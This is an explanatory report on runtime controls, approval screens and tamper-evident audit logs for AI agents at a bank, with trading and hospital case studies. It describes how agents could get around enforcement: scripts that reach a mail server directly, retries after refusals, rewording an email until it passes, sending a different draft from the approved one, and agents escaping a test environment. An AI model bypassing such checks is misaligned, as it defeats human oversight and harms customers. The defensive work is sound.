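- The agent may not process personal data for a purpose that needs consent, such as marketing, until the customer has given it.
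- It may use data only for purposes the firm has declared.
- A tool call may contain only the kinds of data its purpose requires.
- After a customer asks for erasure, the agent may not disclose that customer's details.

The monitor accepts consent only from the firm's own consent records. If a customer writes, "I already agreed to marketing yesterday," the monitor treats that as ordinary text.

The researchers built four agents, one each for a shop, an airline, a medical records system and a bank's checks on new customers. Each faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each rule. Half came from a program that reworded a few basic requests, for instance by adding urgency or legal jargon. The other half opened with a prompt copied from published collections of attacks. With no monitor, the shop and bank agents broke the consent rule in every dialogue designed to make them do so.

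The researchers also tried two stateless checks, neither of which kept a record of whether the customer had consented. One blocked any tool call that contained payment details, a date of birth, a government ID or health data. On the bank's agent, it stopped none of the consent breaches but flagged 98% of harmless dialogues, because a bank needs such data to check who its customers are. The other was Presidio, Microsoft's software for recognising personal data. It flagged at most 2% of harmless dialogues on any agent, but it also let through every consent breach at the bank.

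C-Trace let through no breaches and flagged no harmless dialogues when it had perfect information about the data in each message. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that this is largely "by construction". A separate program judged whether each attack had succeeded, but it read the same record of events and applied the same policy as the monitor, so the result shows that the rules work as written.

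Before C-Trace can apply its rules, another component must label the kinds of personal data in each message or call, such as an email address or a diagnosis. The more informative test measured what happened when those labels were wrong. The researchers removed labels at random to see how many breaches got through, and separately added false labels to see how many harmless dialogues the monitor flagged. The table gives the worst result for any agent and rule.

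| Share of labels affected | Breaches let through when labels were missing | Harmless dialogues flagged when false labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The rule on declared purposes let no forbidden actions through even when half the labels were missing, but only because the experiment left the information about purposes intact. The missing labels made the consent rule less effective, because it applies only to events labelled as containing personal data. If the labelling component misses the address in a marketing email, the rule doesn't apply and the email goes out.

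Real labelling errors may do more harm than random ones. A labeller that fails on one address format will fail on it every time, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. Kahani and colleagues recommend blocking an action when the labels for high-risk data are uncertain. The example bank can avoid the problem for marketing by requiring consent for every call to its marketing email tool, whatever the message's labels.

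All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with instructions never to refuse a request. This setup is sensible for testing the monitor alone, since a firm can't count on the model to refuse. But it also means that the number of breaches without a monitor is a poor predictor of how a current agent would behave. A stronger model might also express personal data in ways that a labelling component misses.

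Kahani and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini the text of the GDPR, without their own rules, and had it judge 251 of the breaches. It classified 88% of them as breaches, but only 71% of those involving consent. The disagreements were about when consent is required to reuse a support channel for another purpose. The researchers describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the GDPR, not the only one.

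### What a small test of attacks can prove

Runtime enforcement adds too little delay for speed to be a serious objection. Aegis checks tool calls before they run and can allow them, block them or hold them for a person to review. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and that the delay was under 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A call to a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds. C-Trace's rules took about two microseconds per event, though a good labelling component would add to that.

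The evidence on protection is weaker. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Someone selected those attacks, but even if they had been a random sample of the attacks a bank will face, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. Real attackers also keep trying until something works, then repeat it.

The harmless calls were also simple, such as database queries and file reads. At a bank whose agents make 10,000 calls a day, a 1.2% false positive rate would mean 120 wrongly flagged calls, and the bank's borderline cases would probably push the rate higher. The test supports Nian and colleagues' claim that it is practical to check actions in advance and keep a protected record of them. They do not claim that Aegis makes agents safe.

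Blocking more attacks can also mean blocking more legitimate work. In *Parallax* (2026), a similar control blocked 277 of 280 attacks at its normal setting and none of 50 harmless actions. At its strictest setting, it blocked all 280 attacks and 36% of the harmless actions. The three attacks that got through at the normal setting were ambiguous, so stopping them meant blocking many harmless actions that looked similar. One of the three sent data to an address that looked like a validation service.

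Developers can also fit their rules to a test. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that its rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of its own 300 scenarios, and in 97.0% after the developers loaded four optional rules for compatibility with the benchmark. A bank can't write such rules for an attack that nobody has described yet.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tests hand-written rules in several fields. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the banking example, the trigger is an attempted transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The paper tests similar rules on a simulated household robot given dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with them it carried out none. The rules also reduced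 the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The researchers based these rules on descriptions of the dangers in the test, which helps explain the perfect score. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, compared with all eight for the hand-written rules. One of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, which would stop it from watering plants. Similarly, banning an agent from sending any email would keep it within the bank's marketing rules but would also block legitimate email.

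Controls that do well in such tests can still fail to recognise a dangerous action. With *AIRGuard* (2026) in place, eight attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini and nine against one built on GPT-5.3-codex. As with C-Trace's missing labels, most of the failures were in recognition. The control did not identify the decisive action as dangerous in five of the eight attacks and six of the nine.

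The bank can use Sapien's approach in its own tests and assume that an attacker already controls the agent. The tester then looks for any permitted sequence of calls that gets deal data out of the bank. This test is harder to pass than one that checks whether the agent falls for a particular trick, and the result doesn't depend on how well the current model resists manipulation.

### What AWS and Microsoft offer

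AWS has offered all its customers a policy engine since March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), so a bank no longer has to build its own. The engine is attached to a gateway between agents and their tools, and blocks every call that no rule permits. The gateway also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always block, so the model doesn't waste steps on it.

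The rules can be written in Cedar, a language that has no memory of earlier steps. For rules that depend on earlier steps, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a second language, Dogwood. Its rules can require approval before a transfer, limit how many times an agent takes an action, or keep a running total within a budget. They cover only a single session, so they would miss deal data that the example bank's agent saved in its notes during an earlier session. To catch that data, the bank would have to label the notes as deal data or keep a record elsewhere that lasts beyond one session.

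Staff can also describe a rule in ordinary English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS then checks the result for logical errors, such as a rule that applies only to customers who are both gold and platinum members. This can catch a rule that permits nothing or everything, but not one based on a misreading of the law.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in point at which to apply a policy before a call runs, according to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*. Microsoft's free, open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds one, and the company advertises decisions in under a millisecond. Microsoft says the toolkit also works with the company's own software for building agents, where it can confine an agent to a restricted environment. In August, InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026)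 reported on a wider Microsoft design that connects written policies to runtime enforcement and audit evidence.

Product documents like these show a bank where it can place a control and what kinds of rules the control can express. The number of breaches the bank's own rules will miss depends on its data and tools, so it can't be predicted from the documents. AWS specifies that its engine covers the tool traffic that goes through its gateway, so the engine can't control what an agent sends through a separate connection to the mail server.

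### When an action goes around the engine

Every form of runtime enforcement assumes that no action can bypass the engine. Tiffany and colleagues list this among the conditions for Sapien's results, and Kaptein and colleagues call it an unproven assumption about the system's design. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

An agent that can run code is the hardest case. It might write a short script that contacts the mail server directly, so the engine never receives a request to send an email. Or the engine may receive only a request to run the script, and there is no practical way to work out everything the script will do. Tiffany and colleagues avoided this problem in their longer tests by giving none of the agents a tool for running Python code. A bank can give its agent narrow tools, such as one that refunds a fee on a named account, instead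 of general access to the payment system.

It also helps if the agent never holds the passwords for the systems it uses. The gateway can keep them and add them to a call only after the engine has approved it, while the bank's network blocks every other route to those systems. Otherwise, a well-meaning employee who pastes a database password into the agent's instructions could let it bypass the engine.

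The engine can also stop responding, and the bank must then either halt its agents or let them run without checks. Kaptein and colleagues consider halting the only acceptable default where regulation requires the control. A bank that halts its agents will need a spare engine and a way for staff to take over urgent cases, because hardship requests could otherwise go unanswered.

When several agents work at the same time, the shared record may be out of date when the engine reads it. Suppose a customer has received €30 in refunds this month and the limit is €50. Two agents each propose a €15 refund at once. The engine approves both because each would bring the total to only €45, but the customer ends up with €60. Kaptein and colleagues accept small delays in updating the record for most rules, but say the most sensitive information barriers may require a record that is always current. For refunds,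 the engine can reserve the amount before it approves the payment.

If an outside vendor runs the agent and gives the bank only logs, the bank's rules can report breaches but can't prevent them. If the logs arrive each night, an agent that starts in the morning to email customers without their consent can continue all day. Reviewing logs can't fulfill some duties. A US broker, for example, must check orders before they reach an exchange, so a log of orders already placed would come too late.

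The bank can recover some control if the vendor's agent has to use the bank's systems. When the agent sends email through the bank's mail server, the bank can check there whether the customer has consented and block the message if the customer hasn't. If the agent also searches documents through the bank's systems, the bank can record which deal papers it has opened and stop later emails to outsiders. The bank still can't inspect the agent's memory or detect a message sent through the vendor's systems. It should therefore keep deal data away from such an agent unless the vendor agrees to let the bank's engine allow or block each call before it runs.

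## Choosing between blocking, warning and asking a person

When an action breaks a rule, a control can refuse it (a hard block), show the user a message and let them continue (a warning), stop it until a person decides (a hold), or let it through and log it. The bank has to choose one of these for each rule before the agent starts work.

The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the harm, how fast it spreads, how often the rule is wrong and how much harm a delay would do. The example bank can reverse a mistaken €35 refund, but it can't recall an email about a merger. Holding an advertisement overnight does almost no harm, while a customer who waits a week for hardship relief may miss a rent payment.

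*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to combine these responses. The control first blocks actions the firm has forbidden, then allows those listed as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. The firm sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Overly broad categories cause the control to stop safe actions, and overly narrow ones make the list hard to maintain.

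Warnings work poorly for agents because they are designed for a person at a screen. When an agent works alone, the warning goes to the model, which can carry on anyway, so it is little stronger than an instruction in the agent's prompt.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some of the best-documented failures of controls on fast automated systems come from stock trading. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders. The controls must also stop orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit.

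Knight Capital, a US broker, broke this rule on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. On the eighth, the new orders activated an old program that no longer counted the shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

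Knight had controls on orders before they reached these servers, and it had a monitor that showed its positions after each trade. But it had no control at the last point before the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the servers with those coming in. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

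Knight relied on people to notice and react. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitor didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old program there too.

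An automatic limit on Knight's total exposure would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault. The firm had missed this gap in its own reviews because reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

An agent can repeat the same mistake many times. If a software update makes the example bank's agent email every customer the same wrong letter, each email may pass every rule. A hard block that applies once the bank's agents together reach an hourly email limit would limit the damage before anyone knew the cause.

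### Citigroup's 711 messages

Citigroup's London trading arm used hard blocks and warnings on the same screen, and a mistaken order in May 2022 tested both. A trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks. Because a price feed was unavailable, the field the trader used to check the order's value showed minus 58 million, which looked right.

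The system then displayed 711 messages in a single pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time. Of the messages, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large UK banks and investment firms. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The table shows what happened to the order next, using amounts from the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

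| Control | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | Cancelled orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares in one stock | Stopped $248 billion |
| Warnings at order entry | Let the trader override them all with one click | Let $196 billion through |
| Final confirmation | Showed the trader the total of $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | Rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | Stopped $7 billion |
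| Automatic checks during trading | Suspended 242 orders | Suspended $163 billion |
| Live monitoring | Showed staff 284 alerts about large orders | Nobody escalated them |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The automatic controls stopped most of the order, but the controls that relied on a person stopped none of it until the trader spotted the error elsewhere. The final confirmation failed even though it was short and showed the right number. The FCA found that another hard block, on the total value of an order, would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013. London had only a warning for totals above $100 million, and because of the missing price data, it showed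 only that the total could not be found. A control that lacks the data it needs should stop the action, at least where the possible loss is this large.

Hard blocks also need sensible limits. The $2 billion limit on each stock was about 34 times the value of the entire order the trader intended to place. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident.

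FINRA describes several good practices that would have helped here, including having a second data source ready in case the first fails and returning temporary limits to their old values. For orders that trigger a warning, it suggests written steps for staff to follow, a recorded reason for each release and a separate review of those reasons. A bank can use the same procedure when an employee releases an agent's payment. This would rule out a button that overrides hundreds of warnings at once, because nobody could give a reason for each.

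These cases don't show how often warnings work, because regulators publish notices about failures and rarely hear about traders who read a warning and correct their order.

### When doctors override alerts

Hospitals have better figures because their software records how clinicians respond to each alert. A typical alert warns that two drugs may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of such alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reviewed 16 studies and reported an average of 90%.

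A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless, since a patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor the patient closely. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue. It recommends looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The example bank could do this by slipping invented breaches into its reviewers' queue and tracking how many they stop each month.

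If clinicians override most warnings, a hospital might prefer to block the prescription. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. A "nearly hard stop" appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Penn Medicine reported that clinicians in this group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% under the usual practice.

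The university's review board nevertheless ended the trial after six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. None of them came to harm. The group had received 194 alerts, or about 50 for each delay. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many dangerous bleeds the alert prevented, so it can't show whether the benefit outweighed the delays.

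This is a reason for banks to be careful with hard blocks on urgent payments to customers. If a control wrongly blocks hardship relief, the customer needs a quick way to reach someone who can release it, which isn't necessary when the control blocks marketing emails.

### What false positives cost

Reviewing every flagged action can take more staff than a bank has. Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 100 are breaches. Suppose also that a control catches every breach and wrongly flags 1.2% of permitted calls, the rate in the test of Aegis. Staff would then have to review about 1,300 calls a day, of which about 1,200 would be permitted.

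- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.012 ≈ 1,199
- All alarms: 1,199 + 100 = 1,299
- Share of alarms that are real breaches: 100 ÷ 1,299 ≈ 7.7%
- Review time at three minutes each: 1,299 × 3 ÷ 60 ≈ 65 hours a day

That is full-time work for more than eight people, including weekends. As with money-laundering alerts, most of the alarms are false because breaches are rare.

On the same numbers, a hard block on everything the control flags would stop 12 permitted actions for each breach. The block is worth having if the average breach does more than 12 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a permitted action. A leaked merger easily exceeds that threshold, but a refund that is €5 too high probably doesn't. Holding flagged actions for a person to review avoids most of the wrongful refusals, but reviewers spend 39 minutes for each breach they see.

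The bank can save most of that time by holding only high-risk calls, such as large payments and emails with customer data attached. Suppose these make up 2,000 of the 100,000 calls but include 80 of the 100 breaches.

| | Hold every flagged call | Hold flagged high-risk calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches held | 100 | 80 |
| Permitted calls held | 1,199 | 23 |
| Share of holds that are real breaches | 7.7% | 78% |
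| Review time a day | 65 hours | 5 hours |

If the bank only logs the other 20 breaches, they take effect, so this saving makes sense only when the bank can tolerate or reverse them. The calculation also assumes that the control is as accurate on high-risk calls as on other calls, but high-risk calls probably include more borderline cases. If the control wrongly flagged 10% of high-risk calls, the bank would hold 272 calls a day, and only 29% would be breaches. Review would take nearly 14 hours, still far less than 65.

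Having a person approve all 2,000 high-risk calls, not just the flagged ones, would take 100 hours a day.

Another option is to make the control less sensitive. Anthropic did this with the automatic check in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a quick first check by a language model wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of everything the first flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of dangerous ones. On the example bank's 100,000 calls, these rates would mean about 400 false alarms instead of 8,500, but 17 missed breaches instead of about seven. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

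False positives are less disruptive when the agent can deal with them. Claude Code's check returns each refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The check involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This helps less with a bank refund, which can be done properly in only one way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. The bank should pause the agent after repeated refusals, since its next attempt might get around the rule.

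### What people approve

Human approval makes the most sense where the bank has no complete rule, as in hardship cases. A person can read a customer's letter, notice that a payment makes no sense and phone a colleague. A person can also take responsibility for a decision, which is partly why regulators want human oversight.

But approvers can fall into the habit of approving requests without reading them, which Singapore's framework tries to prevent. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone is little evidence of careless approval. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while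 the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This evidence comes from the vendor, which was making the feature the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have damaged their own projects. A bank employee who answers for each payment may be more careful. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same at the start. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

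Many users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

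More informative approval requests do help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

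Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four versions of the approval screen. The table shows three of them.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

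Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. A bank's reviewers may also do worse than these results suggest, because half the requests in the study were unsafe. Reviewers who see one breach in a thousand requests have much less reason to stay alert.

If the bank's reviewers did as well as the best group in this study, they would still approve about 19 of the 80 breaches held each day in the earlier example. Reviewers given the short description would approve 44. A hold is therefore a weaker control than a hard block and does not guarantee that a breach will be stopped.

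The example bank can improve those odds with a better approval screen. For an email to a customer, the screen might display, "This attachment includes account details of 14 other customers." *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. The screen should take these facts from the bank's own records, not from the agent.

People may also judge a whole plan better than a long series of single steps. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Users surely reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that they read the plans. The bank could have a person approve the outline of a complicated hardship case and let rules check the individual steps.

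### When a log entry is enough

Letting an action pass with a log entry is reasonable when the harm is small, the bank can reverse the action and somebody will read the log in time. A €35 refund meets those conditions. Allowing and logging each decision is also the only sensible response when a breach would show only across many cases, as with unequal treatment of customer groups.

Logging is also useful for testing new rules. The bank can run a rule for a few weeks without letting it stop anything and count what it would have stopped. If the rule would have blocked 300 legitimate emails a day, the bank can correct it before customers notice. Breaches get through during the test, so a rule against serious harm should start as a hold.

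Every hold also needs a default for when nobody answers. If an unanswered request eventually goes through, the hold has only delayed it. If it expires, the customer may get nothing. For a refusal of hardship relief, the bank can keep the request open, suspend fees and debt collection in the meantime, and alert a manager after a day.

The table applies these choices to the example bank. It contains no plain warnings because the agent works without a user at a screen.

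| Situation | Response | Why | If the control is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing email without recorded consent | Hard block | The bank can't recall an email, and delay costs little | A customer misses an offer until staff correct the record |
| Email containing an erased customer's account number | Hard block | An exact match is rarely a mistake | Staff check the match and send the email |
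| Email containing only an erased customer's name | Hold | Several people may share the name | The email waits for a reviewer |
| Erasure request close to its deadline | Alert to staff, then to a manager; hard block on closing the case unanswered | There is no action to stop | Staff read an unnecessary alert |
| Outside email after reading deal data | Hard block | A leak is irreversible and could move markets | An employee who has not seen the papers sends any urgent message |
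| Refund within the fee charged and the monthly limit | Pass with a log entry | The amount is small and the bank can reverse it | The bank loses a few euros |
| Refund above the monthly limit | Hold | The customer may have several genuine complaints | The customer waits for the refund |
| Emails or refunds by all agents above an hourly limit | Hard block until a person investigates | One fault can repeat thousands of times | Service slows on a busy day |
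| Hardship relief granted | Pass with a log entry; compare groups over time | Delay hurts the customer, and one case can't show unequal treatment | The bank gives relief that it could have refused |
| Hardship relief refused | Hold, with fees and collection suspended | The decision needs judgement and can do serious harm | The customer waits for an answer but pays no fees meanwhile |

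## Keeping a record that an outsider can trust

Suppose a customer of the example bank complains that the agent emailed her another person's details. The bank replies that its control blocked the first version of the email and that an employee approved a corrected one. An ombudsman can check this only against the audit trail, the record of what the agent did, what the controls allowed or blocked, and who approved its actions. The trail must contain the facts needed to settle the dispute, and the ombudsman needs a reason to believe that nobody at the bank has edited them since.

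### Five conditions for a useful record

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues list five conditions that a record must meet before an outsider can make a defensible judgment about an agent's action. A record can fail any one of them while meeting the other four.

| Condition | Question | How the bank's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent queried a database, but not which customer it looked up |
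| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows the email that went out, but not the attempt that the control blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It lacks a fact that the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email, but not the agent or person that assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record intact? | An administrator can edit an entry without leaving a trace |

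A long log can still fail the first condition. Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, separately from fidelity, the share of necessary fields that those entries include. If a log lists all 1,000 of an agent's refunds but records only two of the five fields needed to reconstruct each one, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 40%. Nian and colleagues don't recommend target scores for firms, and the right targets probably depend on how much harm the agent can do.

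Context is harder to measure because a gap in a log is ambiguous. If the log contains no approval for a payment, either nobody approved it or the system failed to record the approval. A log that marks the start and end of every approval step would help distinguish these cases, though Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

### A log entry for a blocked and retried email

The table shows what the bank might record for the disputed email. The agent's first draft contained an erased customer's account number, which triggers a hard block. The second draft contained only a name matching that customer's, which triggers a hold.

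| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 3 December 2026, 10:02:14 | 3 December 2026, 10:02:31 |
| Task | Complaint 2209, opened by customer 20417 | Same task, marked as a retry |
| Agent | Customer-service agent 3.2, with its model's version | Same |
| Proposed action | Email to customer 20417, with a hash of the full text | Email to customer 20417, with a hash of the new text |
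| Rule | Erased data, version 2.3 | Same |
| Facts used | An account number in the text is on the 10:00 erasure list | No account number matches; one name does |
| Decision | Block | Hold |
| Approver | None | Employee 118, at 10:19:40: "Different person with the same name" |
| Outcome | The mail server received nothing | The mail server confirmed delivery at 10:19:42 |

The approval and the delivery would be separate entries, because nobody should be able to add to an earlier entry.

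If the log left out the first attempt, the email would look like a routine message that an employee had approved. The ombudsman can compare the two texts to find out whether the agent corrected a mistake or kept rewording the email until it passed. The log also has to keep the rule and the facts as they stood at the time. If the bank adds someone to the erasure list on 4 December, a check of the previous day's email against the new list could report a breach that the control could not have detected.

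The approver's entry is only as reliable as the system that writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each attachment before the agent emails it outside. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the policy. For another email, the agent's log, the permission server and the mail gateway all record the same recipient and attachment hash.

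The example bank's approval system, not the agent, should likewise record each approval and tie it to the hash of the exact text approved. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one draft and send another.

### When one missing field makes rules undecidable

Checking a log against a rule can show that an action complied, show that it broke the rule, or be inconclusive. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule becomes undecidable when none of the relevant entries contains a field needed to check it. They call this "not a deep result", but it has large consequences because a field missing from the log's format is missing from every entry.

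The bank bans the agent from sending outside email after it has read deal data. Suppose the log records the time and wording of each document search, but not which documents came back. The agent runs a search and then emails a customer. The email was a breach if the search returned a merger paper, but not if it returned the fee policy. Nobody can tell from the log which it was, and logging another 10,000 searches in the same format won't help. Without a record of the documents returned, the bank also can't show that the agent opened a customer's letter before it proposed to refuse hardship relief.

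The bank can find such gaps before launch by listing the fields each rule uses and checking that the log keeps them all. This works only for rules a machine can check.

How much a gap matters also depends on what the bank is trying to prove. Under the method Zhao and colleagues propose, a single well-documented breach refutes the claim that every email in March complied, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the bank needs evidence that it recorded every email and that each one complied.

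### Chaining entries so that changes show

In an ordinary database, an administrator can change an entry without anyone noticing. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the standard formula:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means that the two are joined end to end, and H is the hash function. Real hash functions are too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the mechanism. Multiply the previous hash by 17, add the refund in euros, and keep the last three digits. Starting from 100, refunds of €35, €40 and €20 give:

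- Entry 1: 17 × 100 + 35 = 1,735, so the hash is 735
- Entry 2: 17 × 735 + 40 = 12,535, so the hash is 535
- Entry 3: 17 × 535 + 20 = 9,115, so the hash is 115

Suppose an employee changes the €40 refund to €90. Entry 2 should then have the hash 585, but the log still has 535. If the employee also changes that hash to 585, the hash of entry 3 should be 965, but the log still has 115. To hide the change, the employee would have to replace the hash of entry 2 and of every entry after it.

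The toy function is easy to cheat because a refund of €1,040 gives the same hash as one of €40. With a good cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

Chains are slow to check. To prove that one randomly chosen entry belongs to a log of 80 million, a firm would have to send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree. Each pair of entries gets a joint hash, each pair of joint hashes gets another, and so on up to a single hash at the top. An auditor who has the top hash needs only the hashes beside the path from the entry to the top. For 80 million entries, that path is 27 levels long and the proof takes about 3 KB. The bank could use such a proof to show the ombudsman that the entry about this customer is genuine without revealing any other customer's entries.

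### Why the bank could still rewrite its whole log

Neither a chain nor a tree protects the log against whoever runs it. In the toy example, the bank can replace 535 with 585 and 115 with 965, and the numbers are consistent again. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the log's operator is untrustworthy and may even show different versions to different people.

The remedy is to put the latest hash somewhere the bank can't change it. If an auditor received the hash 115 on the evening of 3 December, a log in which the same entry has the hash 965 is clearly not the original. There are several ways to do this, and a firm can combine them:

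- **Signatures.** The bank signs each latest hash with its private key. It could still sign a second version later, but an auditor who holds the signed 115 can prove that it came from the bank.
- **Outside timestamps.** An independent service signs the hash together with the time, so the bank can't rewrite the log in March and claim that it dates from December.
- **Copies held by others.** Auditors, regulators or a public register keep the hashes. They have to compare what they receive, because the bank could send each of them a different one. Crosby and Wallach suggest that the operator could publish the hash, for example in a newspaper, so that everyone gets the same one.

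*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of, but says that timestamping services and public logs can do a similar job. Those simpler options are probably enough for a bank with a regulator and an outside auditor.

None of these methods protects entries made since the last hash left the bank. If the bank sends a hash every evening, it can rewrite that day's entries until then. Sending one every hour shortens that window and adds almost no data, because a typical hash is 32 bytes. Starting late is a more serious problem, since signing last year's log today can't show that nobody changed it before the signing. Somebody also has to check the log against the hashes to detect tampering.

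### Recording each action before it happens

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) applies these methods to agents. Its design divides the work among four separate components. A planner, which can be a language model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or refuses them. An "effector" carries them out and is the only component with the credentials to change anything. A recorder signs each entry and links it to the one before.

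The effector must wait for the recorder to confirm the entry before acting. If no other component can make changes, every change then has an entry. The example bank could likewise set up its email tool to send nothing until the log service confirms the entry. The drawback is that the agent stops working whenever the log service does.

The system also stores the data the agent received from its tools, so a verifier can replay a task with that data instead of today's. Replay works for the fixed parts of the system, but it can't reproduce the model's choices once the supplier has retired the model.

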